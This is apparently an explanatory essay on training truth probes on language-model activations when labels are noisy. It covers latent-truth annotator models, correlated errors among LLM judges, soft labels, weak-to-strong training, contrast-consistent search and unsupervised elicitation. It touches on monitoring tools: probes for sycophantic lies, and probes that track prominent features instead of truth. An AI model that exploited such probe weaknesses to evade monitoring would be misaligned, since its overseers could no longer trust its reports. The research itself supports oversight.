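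Grading annotators against labels that come from the same annotators sounds circular. It works because a reliable annotator agrees more often with everyone else. In the example, the best annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of statements, while the two weaker ones agree with each other on only 52%. Let $c$ be twice an annotator's accuracy minus 1. If errors are independent, the rate of agreement between two annotators minus their rate of disagreement equals the product of their $c$ values. The three pairs give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so for the best annotator

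$$c = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04}} = 0.8,$$

which is an accuracy of 90%. The same sum gives 60% for the others.

The method would fit the agreement rates equally well if every label were reversed and every annotator were worse than chance. Starting from the vote shares normally leads to the right solution. But on a dataset consisting entirely of misconceptions, most untrained annotators could be wrong more than half the time, and the method would then return the reversed labels with high confidence.

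Keeping separate error rates for true and false statements can make a large difference. The earlier annotators, for example, mark 40% of true statements as false but never mark a false one as true, so a single "true" vote from one of them shows that the statement is true, however many of the others vote "false". In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) with three labels per item, the Dawid-Skene method recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority vote recovered 85.4%. The gap widened when the annotators' error rates depended on the true class, with Dawid-Skene recovering 88.1% and majority vote 79.4%.

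### Hard statements, and a probe that votes

The error tables assume that an annotator is equally accurate on every true statement. Raykar and colleagues admit that this isn't entirely true, since some radiologists are better at spotting certain kinds of tumour. Nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their agreement on easy cases has nothing to do with overall skill.

Some models therefore estimate the difficulty of each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's model with GLAD, which gives each annotator a single ability and each item a single difficulty. GLAD has fewer numbers to estimate, but it can't represent an annotator who mostly errs in one direction. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) keeps Dawid and Skene's separate error rates and adds item effects, including difficulty and how easily annotators can guess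 the answer.

However, item difficulty in GLAD can't account for popular misconceptions. A good annotator's accuracy in the model falls toward 50% as items get harder, but never below it, whereas someone who is right about most things can be wrong about a popular myth nearly every time they are asked.

Raykar and colleagues' main contribution is to train the classifier and the annotator model together. If the classifier is a truth probe, its estimate for a statement with activation $h_i$ replaces the general prior odds, which gives

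$$\log\frac{t_i}{1-t_i} = w\cdot h_i + \text{constant} + \sum_j y_{ij}\left[\log\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} + \log\frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j}\right].$$

The probe's prediction in effect counts as another vote, whose influence depends on the probe's confidence. After each round, the probe trains again on the updated $t_i$. This can help when a statement has only one or two votes, because the probe has learned from similar statements.

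Joint training estimates the true labels and trains the classifier at the same time. It was tested on 2,115 regions from mammograms, with biopsy results as the truth. Five simulated radiologists supplied the labels, two of them good and three not much better than chance. The jointly trained classifier had an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.882 after training on majority-vote labels and 0.915 after training on the biopsy results. In another comparison, joint training reached 0.905, while estimating the labels first and then training the classifier reached 0.884. The simulation made the radiologists' errors independent, as the method requires.

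A smaller test used four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions. The classifier again did better with joint training than with majority voting (0.879 against 0.828), but the recovered labels were hardly better (an AUC of 0.944 against 0.937).

A truth probe has thousands of inputs, while those mammogram classifiers had 27. A probe with more weights than training statements can fit every $t_i$ exactly, a problem that the medical tests couldn't reveal. Its predictions then only repeat the $t_i$ from the previous round, so each new round counts the annotators' labels again until every label looks certain. A penalty on the weights reduces this problem. A researcher could also score each statement with a probe that hasn't trained on it, as confident learning does.

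A prior can similarly keep the annotators' tables from becoming extreme. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (Rodrigues, Lourenço and colleagues, 2018) places a prior on every table, so an annotator who has labelled only three statements, all correctly, doesn't count as infallible.

### When most annotators are wrong

All these models estimate reliability across many statements. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a rule that needs only one. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

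Their example is the false statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. Votes for "yes" therefore fall short of the predictions, and the rule picks "no". Weighting votes by confidence doesn't correct the answer here, because the people who are wrong are about as confident as those who are right.

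We can apply the rule to the myth that humans use only ten per cent of their brains. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators mark it true and predict on average that 90% will do so. The other 30 mark it false and predict on average that 75% will mark it true. The average prediction across all 100 is 85.5%, but only 70% marked it true, so the rule labels the statement false.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for 80 general-knowledge questions, which look more like a varied truth dataset. On most of those questions, people predicted that answers would be split nearly evenly, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

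The rule requires that some annotators know the answer and realise they are in the minority. If all the annotators believe the brain myth and expect everyone else to believe it, the correct answer can't be recovered from their votes. The rule also doubles the annotators' work. For a truth probe, it seems best suited to likely misconceptions, where ordinary voting does the most harm.

### Two annotators with the same misconception

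Even a small correlation between annotators' errors can mislead these methods. In the three-annotator example, the two weaker annotators are both wrong on 16% of statements if their errors are independent. Suppose a few shared misconceptions raise that to 19%, while each remains 60% accurate. They then agree with each other on 58% of statements, exactly as often as each agrees with the best annotator, so the latent-truth model estimates that all three are 70% accurate. When the best annotator says "true" and the others say "false", the model gives a probability of 0.3 that the statement is true, instead of the 0.8 it gave when errors were independent. The correct probability, allowing for the shared errors, is 0.81. With any more overlap, the model estimates that the weaker annotators are more accurate than the best one.

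The earlier dataset of 1,000 statements gives a more extreme case. Two laypeople label all 100 misconceptions true and get everything else right, so each is 90% accurate. A specialist knows that the misconceptions are false but mislabels a random 5% of all statements.

| Annotator | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each layperson | 90% | 100% |
| Specialist | 95% | 86% |

The two laypeople never disagree with each other, so the model estimates that they are perfectly accurate and labels every misconception true with certainty. Supplying the specialist's real accuracy wouldn't fix this. If each layperson independently accepted a fifth of the 500 false statements, they should disagree on about 160 of them. They disagree on none, which under the model is far more likely if they are always right. Joint training doesn't help either, because a probe trained on these labels can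 learn to classify the misconceptions as true, and its outputs then support the laypeople's labels.

People do share errors like this. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to price artworks. For a piece worth \$100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above \$30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each of them.

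### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Using several language models as annotators is cheap, but their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

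Some of this overlap may come from bad answer keys. Both leaderboards use questions from MMLU, where Gema and colleagues found a substantial share of faulty questions. If two models give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, the leaderboard records a shared error. This would affect accurate models most, since faulty questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors. Bad keys are unlikely to explain all the agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

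The pattern continues in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two different prompts. The average correlation $\rho$ between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

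The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation $\rho$ can never raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about five. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

This number measures how much the votes repeat one another, not how often the majority is right. The majority vote of the three frontier judges was 93.3% accurate. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open models counted as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was only 91.5% accurate because some of its members were much weaker. So it isn't worth recruiting poor annotators just for variety.

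In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Identifying the best model requires some questions with known answers.

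Confidence doesn't reliably expose these errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions, and gave it consistently when asked repeatedly. All four models tested were wrong on six of the 46 questions. The sample is small, and some questions may be faulty.

### Allowing for shared errors

A latent-truth model can include the dependence instead of assuming it away. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges:

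$$\log\text{-odds of true} = b_0 + \sum_j a_j\,y_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk}\,y_j\,y_k.$$

Here $y_j$ is judge $j$'s vote. If two judges tend to make the same mistake on false statements, $b_{jk}$ is negative, and when both vote "true", their votes count for less than two separate votes would. In a simpler version, the judges' dependence is the same for both classes, so the pair terms cancel and leave a weighted vote whose weights already account for the overlap.

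Ignoring dependence between judges can provably cause errors even when every judge is better than chance. In one construction, judges usually agree on the right answer for items in one class, but sometimes nearly all of them agree on the wrong answer. A method that assumes independence treats this wrong agreement as decisive evidence, and adding judges never removes the errors.

When six language models served as judges and no labels were used for training, the full model was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent. Accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.90 on whether a passage answers a question and from 0.72 to 0.79 on toxicity. It rose from 0.61 to 0.68 on whether a news summary is factually consistent with its article, which is the closest of the three tasks to judging truth.

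Better modelling can't always recover the true label, though. In the dataset with two laypeople and a specialist, the laypeople's votes on misconceptions look exactly like their votes on true statements. A dependence-aware model could treat the laypeople as one voter, but that voter and the specialist would still disagree on 14% of statements, and agreement alone can't show which of them is right. Choosing between them takes outside information. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share.

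Such a set may also show that a simple method is enough. On eight factuality datasets, a trained selector that could choose among majority voting and several alternatives chose majority voting every time.

### When there is no single label to recover

On a contested claim, a latent-truth model can turn a close vote into near certainty. Suppose ten annotators are each 95% accurate on a dataset of mostly plain facts. On "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment", six vote "true" and four vote "false". The four "false" votes cancel four of the "true" votes. The remaining two carry odds of 19 to 1 each, which multiply to $19^2$, or 361 to 1, so the model gives the claim a 99.7% probability of being true. That would be right if four careful annotators had made chance errors about a plain fact, but here the annotators disagree for other reasons, which the model cannot represent.

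Some research in language processing treats disagreement among annotators as information. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits two earlier works in particular. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) showed that when people disagree about what can be inferred from a text, the text itself is often ambiguous. Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences that come from interpretation rather than mistakes.

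If ambiguity causes disagreement, people and models should disagree about the same texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Three doctoral students and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts for each study, using the same written rules. The researchers measured disagreement among the models on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 0.5 (an even split). In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts the students labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts the students disagreed about. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

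Difficulty could produce the same pattern, since both people and models can make mistakes on hard texts. Rewriting the rules for one task gives better evidence of ambiguity. With clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so much of their earlier disagreement must have come from the rules. Agreement between students and models also rose for most of the recent models, although two older small models did worse with the longer instructions.

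A single model's uncertainty is a weaker guide. Inoshita and colleagues had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment, and compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of human labels. The correlations were only 0.20 to 0.24, while a smaller model trained on human emotion labels reached 0.47. Nakamura and colleagues instead compared models with one another. The two studies' tasks also differed greatly, with two possible labels in one and 28 in the other.

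Neither study concerns truth, but disagreement among models could be an easy way to find statements that need rewording or a closer look. It would miss misconceptions that the models share.

### Training on the votes

Instead of choosing one label, a researcher can train the probe on a soft label, the share $v$ of annotators who voted "true". Raykar and colleagues note that this amounts to treating each vote as a separate training example. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, the equivalence is exact. If $R$ annotators vote on a statement and the probe's estimate is $p$, the losses for the separate votes add up to

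$$-\sum_{j=1}^{R}\left[y_j\log p + (1-y_j)\log(1-p)\right] = -R\left[v\log p + (1-v)\log(1-p)\right].$$

The right-hand side is $R$ times the loss for one example with the soft label $v$. With seven "true" votes and three "false" ones, both losses are lowest at $p = 0.7$. The two methods differ only if some statements have more votes than others, because counting each vote separately then gives those statements more weight.

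With soft labels, a difference-of-means probe splits each statement between its true and false averages in proportion to the votes, much as it splits a statement with a target of one half. When annotators make independent random errors, soft labels use the data slightly better than majority labels because a unanimous statement counts for more than a split one. The table gives the number of statements needed to match 1,000 clean labels, for two groups of three annotators with the same average accuracy. It assumes balanced classes, activations that vary widely compared with the distance between the true and false averages, and, in the last row, that each annotator's accuracy is known.

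| Label for each statement | Accuracies 70%, 70%, 70% | Accuracies 90%, 60%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One vote from a random annotator | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| Majority of three | about 3,100 | about 2,930 |
| Share of three votes | 2,750 | about 2,580 |
| Latent-truth probability | about 2,700 | about 1,540 |

The latent-truth model is hardly worth the extra effort when the annotators are equally good. When they differ, it requires about 40% fewer statements than soft labels. Nearly all of that reduction comes from identifying the best annotator, since using that annotator's labels alone would require about 1,560 statements.

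### What a label of one half hides

A soft label records how annotators split, but not why. Suppose two annotators disagree on three statements. On "The city of Lyon is in France", one clicked the wrong button. On "Male platypuses are venomous", one knew the answer and the other guessed. On a claim about the minimum wage, both know the research but interpret it differently. All three statements get the label 0.5, so training treats them alike.

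The best treatment differs in each case. A third vote would probably settle Lyon. For the platypus, a latent-truth model could give more weight to the better annotator: with accuracies of 90% and 60%, the probability that the statement is true is 0.86, not 0.5. The same model would give the minimum wage statement an equally confident label without good reason. A researcher should therefore keep the individual votes, record who cast them, and ask for a short explanation when annotators disagree. One vote out of two is also much weaker evidence of a real dispute than 50 out of 100.

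Language models can also supply soft labels by giving a probability for each category. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared three models with repeated human judgements about opinion in news sentences and hate speech in online comments. In all six comparisons, the full probabilities were closer to the human vote shares than the model's single preferred category. This is an easy test to pass, because a single category can never match a divided vote. When Wang and Li used the models' outputs directly in a statistical analysis, the probabilities did better than single categories in only five of nine cases. After they corrected the outputs with a sample of human labels, the probabilities did better in all nine.

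*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to truth probes. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B's activations to detect answers that a given passage doesn't support. Two automatic labellers judged each answer. One looked for the reference answer's wording or something close to it, and the other was a language model, Mistral-7B. They tended to disagree on borderline answers, such as a paraphrase that goes slightly beyond the passage. Activations also varied more for these answers, which Salehmohamed and colleagues interpret as a sign that Llama was less certain. They give no figures for this difference, and it may arise because borderline answers are more varied in content.

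They also define a soft label that blends the two verdicts, but leave testing it to future work. They trained all their probes on Mistral's labels alone. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.858 on new answers, but those answers were also labelled automatically, so the probe may have learned some of the labeller's mistakes along with the signs of an unsupported answer.

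## Can a few good labels, easier questions or no labels do better?

A few carefully checked labels can beat many noisy ones, especially when the noisy ones share a systematic error. Training on easy questions works well when the hard questions are of the same kind, but the true answer to an easy question is usually also the popular one, so these questions rarely help distinguish truth from popular belief. Methods that use no labels can do about as well as training on good labels on standard benchmarks, but they tend to find whichever feature stands out most in the activations, which may not be truth. Researchers have tested easy questions and unlabelled methods on truth probes, but the main evidence on using fewer, better labels comes from fine-tuned language models.

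### What is a good label worth?

For random errors, we can work out an exchange rate. A difference-of-means probe needs $1/(1-2r)^2$ labels with flip rate $r$ to match one clean label. If a clean label costs $c$ times as much as a noisy one, the noisy labels are the better buy as long as

$$c\,(1-2r)^2 > 1.$$

Checking labels properly becomes worthwhile once the flip rate passes 15% if a checked label costs twice as much as an unchecked one, or 34% if it costs ten times as much.

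Adding more labels with the same systematic errors can't make up for those errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 statements, about 80 correctly labelled misconceptions achieved what doubling the dataset could not.

Much of the research on this choice grew out of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In its experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically closed about half of the performance gap between that weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80% on language tasks. Ordinary training closed only about 10% of the gap on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. These experiments took the bad labels as given, with no option of paying for better ones.

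Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, added that option. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3 8B itself rather than training probes on its frozen activations. Cheap labels came from a much smaller model at a notional price of \$0.10 each, and good labels came from the datasets themselves at \$1 each. They trained Llama on the cheap labels first and then on the good ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three sets of common-sense and reading questions. The last column is approximate and is calculated from the prices.

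| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels, share of all labels | Cheap labels, share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose divide these results into three regimes. With a small budget (quantity-dominant), more cheap labels still improve the model, so all the money should go on them. With a large budget (quality-dominant), the researcher can afford enough good labels to train on those alone. In between is a mixed regime, where more cheap labels would help little but the researcher can't afford to rely on good ones alone.

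If label errors were purely random, a difference-of-means probe would have no mixed regime. Every noisy label would add the same amount of information, so the kind of label that gave more information per dollar would be the best buy at any budget. We would expect a mixed regime if the small model's errors followed a pattern, though fine-tuning could also show diminishing returns for other reasons.

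Stronger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU questions, 256 good labels were enough to bring out most of Llama-3 70B's ability, while 1,024 were not reliably enough for Llama-3 8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, although its earlier training may have made these questions unusually easy.

Adding more labels may also soon bring little benefit. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained probes to estimate a model's uncertainty, normally from 1,800 examples. Using two or four times as many brought small gains on familiar data and less consistent ones on unfamiliar data. A researcher who already has a couple of thousand labels may therefore gain more by checking them than by collecting more.

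It is less clear which labels to check. Mallen and Belrose tried buying good labels for the examples the partly trained model was least certain about. At a budget of \$257, this gave 79% instead of 77%, which is within the margin of error, and at larger budgets it gave no gain. With a truth probe, the same rule would miss any misconception the probe had already learned with confidence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports a filter that kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. It helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were.

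Sometimes a better labeller costs little more. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared automatic ways of marking a model's answers as right or wrong for probe training. Using a language model as judge consistently gave a higher AUC than matching the wording of a reference answer. Some of that gain may come from marking the test answers more accurately rather than from training a better probe.

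Fine-tuning a model on weak labels can also improve a probe that is then trained on correct ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 78% when the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels. But fine-tuning changes the activations, so the probe no longer reads the original model, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to monitor that model.

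### Easy questions with sure answers

Another way to get good labels is to ask only questions whose answers are beyond doubt, as Marks and Tegmark did with their cities, and hope that the probe also works on harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this hope on school and college science, general knowledge and maths problems. They measured

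$$\frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}},$$

where each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or nothing. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy questions were nearly as good for training as hard ones.

One method used by Hase and colleagues is close to a truth probe. It joins a question to each possible answer, scores the activation at the last token with a linear classifier, and picks the answer with the highest score. They used these probes on Llama-2 70B to test when easy labels are better than hard ones. If hard labels cost twice as much, spending the same money on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. When they mislabelled hard questions at twice the rate of easy ones, easy labels did better once the error rates reached about 20% for hard questions and 10% for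 easy ones. This is consistent with the exchange rate for random errors, since it takes 1.8 times as many labels at a 20% flip rate to match labels at 10%.

Larger jumps in difficulty weakened the effect. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues couldn't check whether some of the test questions were in the models' training data. In chess, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that training on easy puzzles improved a model's results overall but not on hard puzzles.

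Difficulty is only part of the problem for a truth probe. In the example with 1,000 statements, the easy ones are the 450 truths that people believe and the 400 falsehoods that they don't. We can train a difference-of-means probe on those alone, with perfect labels, and compare it with the earlier probes:

| Training data | Angle from the truth axis | Misconceptions compared with unbelieved truths |
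|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 statements, correct labels | 35° | Rank lower |
| All 1,000, with 100 misconceptions labelled true | 48° | Rank higher |
| Only the 850 easy statements, correct labels | 45° | Tie |

Leaving out every doubtful statement removes the bad labels, but the probe then gives equal weight to truth and to what people believe. How it classifies misconceptions therefore depends on which of the two the model represents more strongly. Annotators can also mistake a misconception for an easy question, because people who believe a popular myth may be quite sure of it.

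Truth probes don't always work on statements unlike those they were trained on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on simple statements from six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the type of probe hardly mattered. However, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task often failed on another, and suggests that models represent correctness differently for different kinds of reasoning.

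These findings are compatible, because a question can be harder without being a different kind of question. Hase and colleagues mostly made questions harder while keeping the subject and format similar. Poulis and colleagues changed the form of the statement, and found that in early layers, probes trained on plain city statements failed on negated ones. A model's later training may also affect how well probes transfer. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred between ordinary truths and sycophantic lies much better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in models further trained to chat.

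### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to look for a truth direction without labels. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation for each.

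The most obvious difference within a pair is its last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term pushes the smaller probability toward zero. Without it, the probe could get zero loss by outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

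Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test labels and kept the better one, which uses a small amount of information from those labels.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after balancing them between the two options. Logistic regression trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model's answers (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. Several of the datasets concern the sentiment or topic of a text, so these averages don't measure factual truth alone.

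### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

A probe for what most people believe can also satisfy this loss, because it can be just as consistent and confident as a probe for truth. For example, people who think that humans use only ten per cent of their brains also reject the opposite claim.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question mentions a city, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero. The proof shows only that such a probe exists, and whether training finds it depends on how prominent the property is in the activations.

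To give film reviews a prominent property besides sentiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to them at random, then gave them to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The unlabelled methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though they may only have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments.

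In a subtler test, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the text in question. Its earlier examples showed only that she answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, but almost half gave her wrong answer about companies and the rest gave the right one.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction along which the pairs differ most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, which suggests that the consistency loss contributes little to CCS's results. In the example with 1,000 statements, PCA gives a direction about 45 degrees from the truth axis, the same as training on the easy statements. If the model represented belief 20% more strongly, the angle would grow to 52 degrees, compared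 with 40 degrees for a difference-of-means probe with correct labels.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, adds that CCS doesn't find a unique direction. He ran it on UnifiedQA for 20 rounds, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. Removing the difference-of-means direction, which is computed from labels, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels to chance. Probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, so scores on those datasets should be compared with 75% rather than 50%.

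### Letting the model label its own data

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) also starts without labels, but it produces a labelled dataset instead of a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for the set of labels with the highest score on

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}.$$

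Here $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, as it could if all the labels followed one idea that the model already represents. The labels would also be easy to predict if every example were marked "true", so the score subtracts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both marked true.

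The search begins with eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely under the model, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck early.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the finished labels. The reference labels in this table are the benchmarks' own correct labels for the first two tasks, and crowdsourced human labels for the third:

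| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA answers | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Preferred chatbot replies | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM did better than human labels on the chatbot replies, where only one person had judged each training example. It also did much better at picking which of two blog posts a man had written, with about 80% accuracy against an estimated 60% for people. But the human training labels for that task were easy to beat, because there were only 48 of them and 53.8% were right. If their errors were random, it would take over 170 such labels to match one correct label.

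ICM's errors also do less harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and models prompted with ICM's labels still did substantially better. This seems to conflict with the probe experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where random errors did less harm than a weak supervisor's. The results may differ because a weak supervisor's errors can teach a strong model new mistakes, whereas ICM's errors are mostly ones the model already makes. For a probe meant to report what the model treats as true, labels that share the model's mistakes might even be better than correct ones.

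ICM can't find an idea that the model doesn't connect with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. They also couldn't rule out that Llama had seen the benchmarks' answers during training. Nobody seems to have trained a truth probe on ICM's labels.

### Less convenient data

Most tests of these methods use convenient data, in which no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these conveniences one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tested CCS and PCA probes, a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's easy number comparisons, and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels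 examples guided by its earlier labels. All their tests used base versions of Llama 3.1.

To make another feature stand out, Canavan and colleagues added a line to maths problems stating that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and question marks to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it is the most prominent of these features to the model.

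The political test, which uses statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, is closer to an ordinary truth dataset. Its labels for factual correctness and political leaning are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly tracked political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all of them still tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in news comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

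Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. CCS and PCA probes got much worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, but did as well as usual or better when all were incorrect, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. They also tested detection of malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. No method trained on these sets exceeded an AUC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons, which the imbalance couldn't affect, reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

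For the last test, they mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good probe would score the maths solutions as clearly true or false and the value judgements somewhere in the middle. They measured

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},$$

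where $G$ stands for the maths scores, $P$ for the political scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. The result is close to 1 for a good probe and 0.5 if the two sets of scores look the same. Every method stayed below 0.6, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two averages were equal, a value of 0.6 would mean that the political scores were spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores. A probe trained on correct maths labels, with a target of one half for the value judgements, did well on both counts. This is some direct evidence for that way of labelling contested claims, at least when they look very different from the factual ones.

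Canavan and colleagues tried combining methods, but no combination worked reliably across the tests. One added the CCS loss on the hard, unlabelled data to an ordinary loss on the easy, labelled data. Others pooled 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the leading PCA directions, and weighted them by agreement with one another or by AUC on the easy data. Pooled PCA directions were the only method that tracked factual correctness more than political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. Weighting by agreement has the same weakness as a vote among annotators who share a misconception, since directions that pick up the same prominent feature will raise one another's weights.

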